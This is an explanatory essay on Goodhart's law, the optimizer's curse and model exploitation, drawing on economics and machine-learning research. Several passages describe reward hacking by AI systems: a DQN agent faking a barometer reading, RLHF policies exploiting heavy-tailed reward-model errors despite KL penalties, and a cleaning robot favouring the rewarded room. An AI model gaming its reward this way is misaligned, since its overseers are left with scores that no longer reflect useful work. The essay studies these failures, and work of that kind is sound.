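# Acting on a wrong model of the world: Goodhart's law, false beliefs and the reliability of planning

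## Proxies, models and the constraints they stand for

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a central bank or a chess program. Few agents can try every action to see what happens, so they plan by predicting what each action would lead to and choosing based on those predictions. The predictions come from a model, the agent's representation of how the world is and how it responds to actions. A model may be a map, a set of equations, a neural network or a few unwritten beliefs. Whether a plan succeeds depends on the world itself, and in particular on its constraints, the conditions that limit what any plan can achieve, whether or not the agent's model includes them.

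An agent whose model does not match the constraints can reason correctly and still fail. Much of the writing on such failures is about Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds roughly that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. Agents also fail because they have false beliefs about things nobody had any reason to distort, and the two problems need different fixes.

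### A reservoir and an old depth table

A hypothetical reservoir manager has to supply farms through a dry season. He can't measure the volume of water directly, so he reads its depth from a gauge and uses a table to convert depth into volume. This spring the result is 60 units. The gauge is accurate, but the table is decades old, and sediment has since settled on the bed, so the reservoir holds only 48 units at that depth. The manager plans to release 50 units and expects to have 10 left, but he ends up 2 units short.

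His goal was sensible and his subtraction was correct. The table was the part of his model that mattered, and the 48 units were the constraint. A survey of the bed would have saved him.

Now suppose he does survey the bed and correct the table. The company that owns the reservoir wants it to hold more water by the end of each spring, so it pays the staff a bonus that rises with the gauge reading. They could earn the bonus by mending leaks, but they find it easier to take the reading on windy afternoons, when the wind piles water up against the dam. This raises the reading without adding any water. The gauge reading is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the company uses in place of the thing it cares about. Proxy failure occurs when optimising a proxy weakens its link to the goal.

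The staff believe nothing false and may know better than anyone how much water there is. A rough way to tell the two faults apart is to ask whether full knowledge of the reservoir would cure the failure. It would cure the manager's but not the staff's, since they would still wait for wind.

The faults can cause each other, though. If the manager's staff take a reading in a gale to earn their bonus, and he plans the summer's releases from it, he is acting on a false belief and runs short much as before. The company also had a wrong model, because it assumed that readings would keep tracking the water after it started paying for them.

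### Scoring a plan

Researchers in machine learning have exact terms for the pieces of this story. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "release 4 units a week while the gauge stands above the red line, and 2 otherwise". A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes. The value of a policy is the total reward that the policy is expected to collect, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the expected (average) result and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

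V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

Suppose the manager earns one point for each unit of water he delivers and loses five for each unit he promises but fails to deliver, and treat the season as a single step. By the old table, a promise of 50 units is worth 50 points and a promise of 45 is worth 45. The actual reservoir lets him deliver only 48 units, so the promise of 50 earns 48 − 10 = 38 points, while the promise of 45 still earns 45. He promises 50, the worse policy, although his reward function is correct. An agent calculates value from both a reward function and a model, so an error in either one distorts the result. An agent that gains on the stated reward while losing on the intended one, as the staff did with their bonus, is usually said to be reward hacking.

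Control is a broader notion than planning. It means steering a system towards a target, usually with corrections based on observation, or feedback. A reservoir manager who fixes the whole season's releases in April has no feedback. One who compares the water level with his table every week will eventually see it fall faster than he expected, and he can cut the releases before the reservoir runs dry, even though the table is still wrong. A false model therefore does less damage to an agent that keeps observing the system. This protection depends on accurate readings. If the manager's staff have inflated the gauge reading, his weekly corrections will steer the reservoir towards the wrong level.

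### The British money equations

Goodhart's law grew out of an attempt to control inflation. Around 1970 central bankers hoped to restrain inflation by restraining the stock of money, which could work only if the amount of money people hold moves predictably with their incomes, prices and interest rates. Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett examined the British figures in 1970, and their first results suggested quite a stable relation, as *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts.

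*The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (Hacche, 1974), a Bank of England study, tested how well such relations had lasted. It fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then used them to predict the next ten quarters. The test was lenient, because each prediction used the actual incomes, prices and interest rates for that quarter and the actual money stock of the quarter before. The equation for broad money (M3, which includes interest-bearing deposits) still predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. The equation for narrow money (M1, which excludes all time deposits) did better, with only two of its ten errors that large.

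Hacche considered whether the equations had left out something important, the estimates were poor, or the economy had changed. He thought each explanation had some merit but put most weight on the last. In September 1971 the Bank had ended ceilings on bank lending, and the big banks had given up their agreement to pay depositors a standard rate. The banks started to bid for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank for a fixed term. Private holdings of these certificates rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million by the end of 1972. Some companies found they could profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money again, which raised measured broad money without a matching rise in trade. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first of 1974, broad money grew by about 75 per cent and narrow money by about 20 per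 cent. When Hacche added the interest rate on certificates to his equations, they fitted better, but the other coefficients also changed, and he concluded that this rate could not explain all of the error.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart proposed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018) gives the background. It is a first-person account that reads as his own, though the blog that reposted it gave no author's name. Countries that adopted monetary targets had each picked the measure of money with the steadiest past relation to incomes. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures that the authorities had picked. The account calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. Goodhart used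 nearly the same words in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*.

The British figures are weak evidence for the law as most people now understand it. According to *The 1981 Budget*, a study of British economic policy, the government did not announce a target for M3 until July 1976, more than two years after the last quarter in Hacche's data. The authorities were paying closer attention to the money figures by then, but nobody between 1971 and 1974 had a published M3 target to game. The relation failed mainly because the Bank changed the rules under which banks competed. The international pattern, in which the chosen measures failed worst, would be better evidence, but the first-person account gives no numbers for it.

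### From money to test scores

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar idea by studying social programmes. His law, published in 1976, is that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to track. Campbell went further than Goodhart by claiming that the activity gets worse as well as the measure.

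One of Campbell's cases was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, which paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores improved. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought such tests might well be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence. Under the payment scheme, the scores no longer indicated what the children knew, and the lessons got worse. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he proposed the law for the United States, although he thought Soviet experience with factory quotas suggested the same pattern.

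The most quoted wording of Goodhart's law came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took up the version in Hoskin (1996), *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, which was "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her essay on the inspection of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), argued that audit had acquired a life of its own and endangered the work it was there to check.

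The popular version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a better slogan than Goodhart's own wording but a worse generalisation. Goodhart described a tendency in the relation between two quantities, whereas the slogan mentions only one measure and allows no exceptions. Yet a thermostat can rely on a thermometer for years without making it less accurate, because nothing in the room gains from a false reading. Writers on artificial intelligence have since divided the law into four variants, according to how the link between measure and goal fails.

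### The Lucas critique

A year after Goodhart's speech the American economist Robert Lucas published an argument about the same kind of breakdown, this time with a theory behind it. Governments at the time tested policies on large statistical models of the economy. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote the standard approach as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is random disturbance, and θ is a set of numbers that the economist estimates from past data. To compare two policies, the economist feeds in two different series for x and leaves θ alone. Lucas's objection was that θ summarises how people decide to spend, invest and set prices, and that those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do. If the rule behind x changes, θ changes with it.

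His example with the largest stakes was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Economists' models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it put up with permanently higher inflation. Lucas described an economy in which producers see the price of their own goods and have to guess how much of any rise is just general inflation. They produce more when inflation surprises them. In simplified form,

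output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose that b is 0.5 and that people expect inflation of 2 per cent. In years when inflation reaches 4 per cent, output runs 1 per cent above trend. An economist who plots such years finds a steady trade-off of half a point of output for each point of inflation, and the finding holds up as long as average inflation stays at 2 per cent. The government then raises inflation to 6 per cent for good. According to the plotted relation, output should run 2 per cent above trend, but it returns to trend once people expect 6 per cent. The value of b also falls as the general price level becomes more erratic, because producers attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less to it.

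The errors could be large. Lucas gave the example of a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The leading forecasting method treated the credit as permanent, but companies that expect a credit to end hurry to invest while it lasts. Assuming a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent a year, he calculated that frequent, short-lived credits could move investment about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then present for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He expected a more realistic treatment of delays to lower that figure somewhat.

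None of this prevents a model from forecasting well. Lucas granted that the big models predicted the next few quarters successfully, but argued that this had no bearing on whether they could compare policies. A planner needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, and a good record under the old policy does not show this. Lucas proposed studying policies as announced and well-understood rules, so that economists could estimate how people respond to the rule itself. Keynesian economists replied that changes of this kind did not explain much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Their objection is about the size of the effect in that decade and does not refute Lucas's reasoning.

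Lucas's problem differs from Campbell's in where the fault lies. A government that wants less unemployment and treats the Phillips curve as a set of inflation and unemployment rates to choose from has a good goal but a wrong model, because the model leaves out how people will respond to the government's plan. The money equations are closer to Lucas's problem than their reputation suggests. Money was a proxy for inflation, but it was only as good as a relation in the central bank's model, and that relation broke down.

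### What an instruction asks and what it assumes

A specification problem is a gap between what someone wants and the instruction, target or reward function they give the agent. The Texarkana contractors described a pure example in their own defence. They argued that they had delivered the higher scores on that one test that the agreement called for, and the problem was that the agreement had set the wrong goal.

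An instruction can also fail because it rests on a false premise. "Keep the gauge above the red line" makes a reading the reservoir staff's goal, when the company wants water. "Release 50 of the 60 units in store" has a worthwhile goal, water for the farms, but 12 of those 60 units do not exist. Better wording of the goal could have fixed the first instruction, but fixing the second would have taken a survey of the reservoir. An agent given an instruction with a false premise cannot carry it out as worded and has to guess what the person would have wanted had they known the facts.

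A model can come to differ from the world by at least five routes:

- It was wrong from the start, as when the first surveyor misjudged the shape of the reservoir bed.
- The world changed after someone made the model, as when sediment settled.
- The agent's own actions changed what the model describes, as when a government's inflation policy changed what people expected.
- Search selected the error: an agent that compares many plans and takes the one with the best prediction tends to pick a plan whose prediction is too good, which in machine learning can take the form of model exploitation, a preference for a policy because the model wrongly predicts that it does well.
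- Somebody had a motive to believe it, as when a manager who dreads a shortage puts off the survey that might reveal one.

The routes can be hard to tell apart in a real case. Hacche could not rule out that his equations had been faulty before 1971. That year's reform changed the banking system the equations described, and the institution that made the reform had also hoped to use them to guide policy.

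## Theory: why the best-looking plan tends to be overrated

Suppose the reservoir manager scores ten release plans with his model and picks the one with the highest score. Each score contains some error, and he overrates about as many plans as he underrates. The plan he picks will still tend to do worse than its score, because a plan can score highest by being good or by being overrated, and usually it is some of both. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, traces the name to a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler.

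### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Let μ be the true value of a plan and V the manager's estimate of it. The estimates are unbiased, which means that if he could estimate the same plan many times over, the average of V would be μ. Call the plan with the highest estimate w and the plan with the highest true value b. Then

V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first inequality holds because no plan is truly better than b, and the second because no plan has a higher estimate than w. The last term is the error in the estimate of b, which averages zero. The first term is how far the chosen plan falls short of its estimate, so the average shortfall is zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof, which doesn't require the errors to be independent or their distribution to have a particular shape.

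The size of the shortfall does depend on such things. Suppose that the true values of the plans follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the errors follow the same curve independently. Each estimate is a value plus an error, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.54, so the winner's estimate averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. Value and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each makes up half of the winning estimate, and the manager who expects 2.18 gets 1.09.

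| Plans compared | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | Best true value on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Searching through more plans improves the manager's result but also makes him overestimate it more. With a hundred plans, both his actual result and his disappointment rise from 1.09 to 1.77. *The optimizer's curse* stresses that the optimizer overestimates what his decisions will bring, though the decisions themselves are not bad. The overestimate harms him when he uses it in other choices. If a neighbour offered him water worth a guaranteed 1.5, he would turn it down for a plan that looks worth 2.18 but delivers 1.09.

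Smith and Winkler began with a harsher case, in which all the plans are equally good. The expected disappointment is then 0.85 times the standard deviation of the estimates for three plans, and 1.54 times for ten. It shrinks when one plan is clearly the best, because that plan tends to be chosen for its true value rather than for an error in its estimate, but it shrinks more slowly than they first reported. For three plans with true values of −1, 0 and 1, and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the 2006 paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22. Their *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) raised this to 0.54 after a reader found a fault in their simulation. In this example, the decision maker picks the truly best plan 73 per cent of the time.

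Errors that all the plans share do less harm. If the manager's rain forecast adds the same amount to every score, it doesn't change the ranking of the plans. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with two equally good plans, where the analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate each one by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one plan looks too good, and the analyst will choose it. If the errors always move together, the chance is 50 per cent and the estimate of the chosen plan is right on average. The old depth table from the reservoir example causes the more dangerous kind of error, because it raises the scores only of plans that call for more water than the reservoir holds.

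### Discounting the winner

A planner can remove the expected disappointment by pulling every estimate towards what it believed before the analysis, which statisticians call the prior. With bell-shaped values and errors, the revised estimate is

prior mean + k × (V − prior mean),

where k is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. In the example k is ½. The winning estimate of 2.18 shrinks to 1.09, which is what the plan delivers on average. Smith and Winkler recommended this remedy, and *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, brought it to a wider audience.

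If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them doesn't change their order, so the planner picks the same plan but expects less from it. The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of the LessWrong post gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents and the noise in that estimate. One box had an almost noiseless estimate of 50. The other nine had very noisy estimates, the highest of which was 60, but each actually held 45 coins. Anyone who took the box marked 60 would have got about five fewer coins than from the box marked 50.

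Other readers asked where the prior comes from. The manager can estimate it from the batch of plans itself. If he knows that his errors have a variance of 1 and sees that his estimates have a variance of 2, he can infer that the true values have a variance of about 1. Gelman and two colleagues used a version of this method, hierarchical Bayes, in a 2007 paper on decision trees. The manager could also re-estimate the winning plan's value from fresh data. The new estimate would be free of the curse because it played no part in the choice.

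Ben-Haim prefers not to use a prior. He asks how wrong a plan's estimate could be before its value falls below a required minimum, and divides that margin by the typical size of the plan's error. Suppose the manager needs a value of at least 1. A plan with an estimate of 3 and an error size of 2 scores (3 − 1)/2 = 1. A plan with an estimate of 2 and an error size of 0.5 scores (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2, so the manager chooses it despite its lower estimate. If he needed 2.5, only the first plan would have any margin. The method needs no prior, but the manager still has to guess the requirement and the error sizes.

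Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning removes this sort of disappointment. It does so only if the prior is right. Suppose the manager thinks the true values of plans have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 0.5, while his errors have a standard deviation of 1 as before. The highest estimate among a hundred plans will be about 2.80. He halves it to 1.40, but he should have divided it by five, since the plan delivers only 0.56 on average.

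A manager who kept a record of his forecasts and results could discover this and shrink his estimates further. He would then be calibrated, meaning that no rule for raising or lowering his estimates according to their size would improve them. Demski points out that Bayesian updating does not guarantee calibration when none of the planner's hypotheses is true. He also doubts that calibration can help with extreme estimates, since a planner has seen few of them. *AISC team report*, a 2023 follow-up from the research programme AI Safety Camp, adds that the best-scoring actions usually lie where designers have little data. The planner therefore has to rely on its prior where it is least able to check it.

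Spreading belief over several hypotheses does not fully solve the problem either. A planner might give five hypotheses about what the farmers need a weight of 20 per cent each. Plan A scores 10 under all of them. Plan B scores 13 under four and 0 under the fifth, so its average is 10.4 and the planner chooses it, although it is worthless if the fifth hypothesis is true. In a reply under Demski's post, one reader objected that value often falls steeply when something essential is lost. If plan B scored −50 under the fifth hypothesis, its average would be 0.4 and the planner would reject it. The objection is fair, but the planner has to know about the steep loss beforehand.

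There are also cases where hedging doesn't help. *Flo's summary for the Alignment Newsletter* describes a slot machine with several levers, only one of which pays, and a player who never sees the results. Pulling the lever most likely to pay maximises expected winnings, so the player loses nothing by treating a best guess as the truth.

### Four ways for the link to break

In the table above, the winner's true value rises with every extra plan. Noise of that kind makes search less rewarding than it looks, but more search makes the result worse only if something else is also wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. Each has a counterpart in planning, where a plan's predicted result corresponds to the measure and its actual result to the goal.

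The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is the same effect as the optimizer's curse. A company that promotes the clerk with the highest exam mark selects partly for luck on the day, just as a manager who adopts the plan with the highest forecast selects partly for forecasting error. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable whenever the measure is inexact.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into conditions where the familiar relation no longer holds. Sometimes the planner has fitted too simple a formula. Suppose a crop responds to x units of fertiliser with a gain of x − 0.1x². Up to one unit, the gain is close to x, so a planner who has seen only small doses may assume that it always equals x. If the farm then pays its workers by the amount of fertiliser they spread, and they keep adding more, the gain will peak at 2.5 with five units and fall to zero at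 ten. In other cases the conditions change at some threshold, as when a wind gauge starts to read low above the speeds it was built for.

The reservoir manager's belief about his stock fails in this second way. Under the earlier scoring (one point per unit delivered, minus five per unit short), he rates promises correctly up to the true 48 units and overrates every larger one. His error would not affect his choice if he considered only promises below 48. If he considered promises up to the 60 units in his table, he would choose 60 and score −12.

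The causal variant arises when a planner acts on something that correlates with its goal without causing it. For example, a teacher who alters students' marks raises them without teaching anybody. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a planner who uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills and forgets that many windmills in one area will slow the wind. The goal is sound and the map was accurate when the planner consulted it, but carrying out the plan makes the map inaccurate.

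*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) describes a small simulation of the same mistake. A dog wants to go out without its coat in sunshine and with its coat in rain. It can see a barometer, which matches the air pressure 90 per cent of the time, and it can press a button that sets the reading to high whatever the pressure is. Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, to play the dog, ten times each. A2C always learned to wait for a high reading. DQN always learned to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat. DQN earned 2.05 points on average, while A2C earned 4.15.

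The reward in this game was correct. DQN failed because it treated a reading it had set itself as evidence about the weather. Ashton suspected that it made this mistake because it learned from a store of past experience that mixed genuine high readings with forced ones. He had not given either algorithm a record of its previous actions, and he thought adding one might solve the problem.

The adversarial variant needs a second party with different aims, such as the reservoir staff who take readings on windy afternoons. Manheim and Garrabrant use the possibly legendary story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The second party need not falsify anything. A pump maker who knows that the manager buys whichever pump does best in a test can test many pumps and offer only those that had a lucky result and also have a high profit margin. The manager will then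 overrate pumps that are especially profitable for the seller.

### Errors with long tails

Plain noise can also ruin a search if very large errors are common enough. With the bell-shaped errors used so far, a plan with an estimate of 10 has an average true value of 5. Suppose the true values are distributed as before, but the errors follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a huge error falls slowly with its size. The chance of an error larger than x falls roughly as 1/x². A plan with an estimate of 10 then has an average true value of about 0.3, and a plan with an estimate of 100 has an average true value of about 0.03. Nearly all of the estimate is error, because a true value of 10 is much rarer than an error of 10. A moderate search still finds a better plan than a random pick would, but a very long search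 does no better than a random pick.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome of heavy optimisation depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large discrepancies tend to coincide with low values of the goal. Optimising the measure there drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. A planner therefore needs to know how the discrepancy is related to the goal as well as how often it is large.

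The most concrete application is to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second network trained to predict people's ratings. The reward model has errors, so developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. They hope that a language model that stays close to the original cannot exploit the errors much.

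Whether a penalty on KL divergence stops a policy from exploiting reward errors depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the frequency of errors of size x falls as 1/x², so that one in 10¹² of the original model's answers mistakenly receives a reward of a million. A new policy gives such answers once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves like the original. Its average reward rises by 1,000 although its answers are no better, and its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02. If the frequency fell as e⁻ˣ instead, the same change in behaviour would produce a divergence of about 1,000, and a penalty of one point per unit of divergence would cancel the gain.

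Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. They also proved that when the error is light-tailed, the best policies become increasingly useful as the penalty for departing from the original model loosens. The reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed error, but they still expected problems with future sources of reward because heavy tails are common in the real world.

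Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw the much stronger conclusion that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on optimisation. They argue that training always leaves some gap between what developers intend and what a system does, and that nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation will turn this gap into harm. It is hard to dispute that some gap always remains. But this does not show how the gap's size is distributed or how it varies with the goal, so the argument depends on their further claim that the harmful case is plausibly the default. For reward models, the measurements by Kwa and colleagues are evidence against that claim, although they are little evidence about other kinds of error.

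### A shared budget

Even without noise in the scores, search can do harm if the goods a planner scores compete with goods it leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world in which several goods draw on the same limited resources and the agent's reward function counts only some of them. Each good has a floor below which it cannot fall, and more of any good uses more of the resources. The paper proves that if the search settles on a state, every uncounted good is at its floor in that state. Otherwise the agent could lower an uncounted good slightly, use the freed resources to increase a counted good and score higher, so it would not yet have reached the best score. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) restates the model and examines its conditions.

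Neth's example has two goods, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, and the budget requires

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best possible state has both goods at about 3.32. Suppose the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, with a utility of 4, and an agent maximises x alone as a proxy for utility. The budget has enough slack for the agent to raise x to 4 without reducing y, which increases utility to 6. After that, the budget constraint binds, and the agent can increase x further only by reducing y. It gives up both remaining units of y to raise x from 4 to about 4.25, and utility falls from 6 to 4.25. Neth notes that experiments with learned reward models have produced similar curves, in which utility rises and then falls.

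Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that such losses can become arbitrarily large. Their proof assumes that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means no good can fall forever while gains elsewhere make up for it. Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees such losses only when some uncounted good has a low enough minimum. In the example the minimum is zero, so the agent ends at 4.25, still better than its starting 4. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible level, although proxies can fail under those as well.

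Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state keeps some uncounted good above its floor. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome. Actual Balance is stricter, and holds if some uncounted good is above its floor today and every feasible state with that good at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing. A world that starts at x = 3 and y = 3 meets this condition, since its utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but one that starts at 2 and 2 does not. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible for the real world, where most things people value are above their floors. His result covers only where the optimisation ends, not how soon the losses begin.

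The agent in this model perfectly understands its constraint. It cuts back the uncounted goods because its goal leaves them out, but a gap in its beliefs could have the same effect. Suppose the reservoir manager cares about the fish downstream as well as the farms, but his model predicts that the fish will be fine however much water he releases. He will rank his plans by farm water alone, as if he did not care about the fish, until a biologist corrects him.

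Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that people can do better by updating the proxy during optimisation so that it tracks whichever goods matter most and least at the moment. Neth objects that anyone who could measure this would hardly need a proxy. He has more hope for a looser rule of stopping when things get worse and building a better proxy before going on. But someone must notice the decline in time, and the effects may be slow to appear.

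### Does every imperfect proxy come under pressure?

John, Caldwell, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, looked for a common mechanism behind failures in neuroscience, economics and ecology. They argue that whenever incentives or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. They add that proxy failure has prerequisites and is often only partial, so a target need not become useless. For example, the reservoir staff would mend a leak if that took less work than faking the gauge reading.

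Such a pressure has an effect only if something can change in response to it. A planner who scores a hundred fixed plans once and picks the best will suffer the optimizer's curse, but the plans cannot adapt to his scoring rule. If he builds the next hundred plans from the winners and repeats this many times, features that his model overrates will spread through them, much as inflated readings spread among staff who earn a bonus for them.

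A commentary published with the article discusses heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to make quick decisions. Heuristics also rely on proxies, but successful ones do not fail through the feedback that John and colleagues describe. The commentary suggests this may be because the people relying on the proxy and the people producing it have the same goal. For example, a visitor to a strange town might choose the fuller of two restaurants. The other diners also want a good meal, so the crowd is a useful sign unless an owner seats the first guests in the window to make the restaurant look busier.

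## Theory: when a wrong model ranks plans in the wrong order

A planner that overrates its plans can still choose well if its model ranks them in the right order. The reservoir manager chose badly because the old depth table made a promise of 50 units look better than a promise of 45, when the reverse was true.

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, built a definition of model exploitation on reversals of this kind. Their subject is the transition model, which gives the probabilities of what the world's next state will be, for each current state and each action. They assume that the agent's reward function is correct. Write J for the true value of a policy and Ĵ for the value that the agent's model predicts. The model is exploitable if the agent can choose between two policies A and B such that

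J(A) > J(B) but Ĵ(B) > Ĵ(A).

Two kinds of wrong model never rank a worse policy above a better one. A model is equivalent to the real world if it puts all the policies in the right order, even if it overestimates the value of every one. A model is trivial if it gives every policy the same value. Bhamidipaty and colleagues proved that every other wrong model reverses the order of at least one pair of policies, provided that some policies really are better than others and that the agent has enough policies to choose from.

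### Why a reversal has to exist

The result is easiest to see for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and then stick to whichever plan the coin picks. Suppose the manager has three plans. His model correctly values the best at 10 and the worst at 0, but it values the middle one at 6 when it is really worth 4. The model still ranks all three correctly. A fourth plan is to toss a fair coin and follow the best plan on heads and the worst on tails. This is worth 5 on average, both in reality and according to the model, so the model wrongly ranks it below the middle plan. The model could avoid all such mistakes only by placing every plan at exactly the right point between the worst and the best, which would make it equivalent to the real world.

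Skalse, Howe and colleagues had used this argument for reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). The argument does not cover agents that cannot remember the result of a coin toss. Such agents follow stationary policies, which choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. For these policies, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed a different argument, based on gradients.

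Suppose the manager's policy has two settings: the probability p that he opens the sluice when the reservoir is full, and the probability q that he opens it when the reservoir is half full. Each policy is a point on a map with coordinates p and q, and its value is the height at that point. The gradient is the direction of steepest climb. Suppose that at some point the true value rises at a rate of 1 as p increases and 3 as q increases, while in the model the rates are 3 and 1. Raising either setting alone increases both the true value and the model's estimate. But if the manager raises p by 0.01 and lowers q by 0.01, the model predicts a gain of 0.02 but the true value falls by 0.02, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair.

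A step like this exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. A model can avoid reversals only if its gradient points the same way as the true one at every policy in the set, and in that case it is equivalent to the real world. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. For functions of this kind, if the gradients line up throughout one small patch of the map, they line up everywhere. Along a contour line of the true value, the predicted value must then stay constant too, because its gradient is also at right angles to the line. Policies with the same true value therefore have the same predicted value, and since the two values rise together, the model puts all the policies in the right order.

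The argument requires a set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. Limiting the agent to good policies doesn't remove the problem, because the set of all policies within some margin of the best contains an open subset. The set of all policies that choose one action in each state at least 99 per cent of the time also contains one.

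If a model reverses the order of policies that are all within one point of the best in the real world, picking the wrong one loses at most a point. The theorem gives no such limit for policies that are within one point of the best according to the model, and these are the policies that a planner tends to find.

### Wrong models and wrong rewards

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward function hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward function. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If she rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is not hackable, because it scores some unequal jobs as equal but never ranks a worse job above a better one. If she rewards only the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

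The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can choose at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic every other day on average. This is worth 1.5 points a day to the owner but earns the robot only 0.5. Cleaning just the attic every day is worth 1 point to the owner and earns the robot 1, so the robot prefers it. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on any set of policies that contains an open subset, a non-trivial proxy either ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does or reverses the order of at least one pair, as it does here.

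Their proof does not carry over to models. Doubling every reward doubles the value of every policy, but changing one transition probability alters the chances of everything that comes later, so value does not change in proportion. The gradient argument covers both cases because it compares two ways of valuing policies, regardless of why they differ.

Any case of model exploitation can also be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Suppose policy A is better than policy B in the real world, but the model ranks B higher. A new reward function can set the reward for each action in each state to how often B takes that action there in the real world minus how often A does, with later occasions counting for less. This rewards whatever B does more often than A, so an agent with the new reward function and a perfect model would prefer B, just as the agent with the wrong model did.

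In the reservoir example, a manager who trusts the old table will promise 50 units rather than 45. So will a manager who knows the true volume but earns a point for every unit he promises, whether or not he delivers it. Someone who saw only this choice could not tell whether to correct the table or the scoring. But the equivalence covers only one pair of policies, so the two managers may behave differently when they face other choices.

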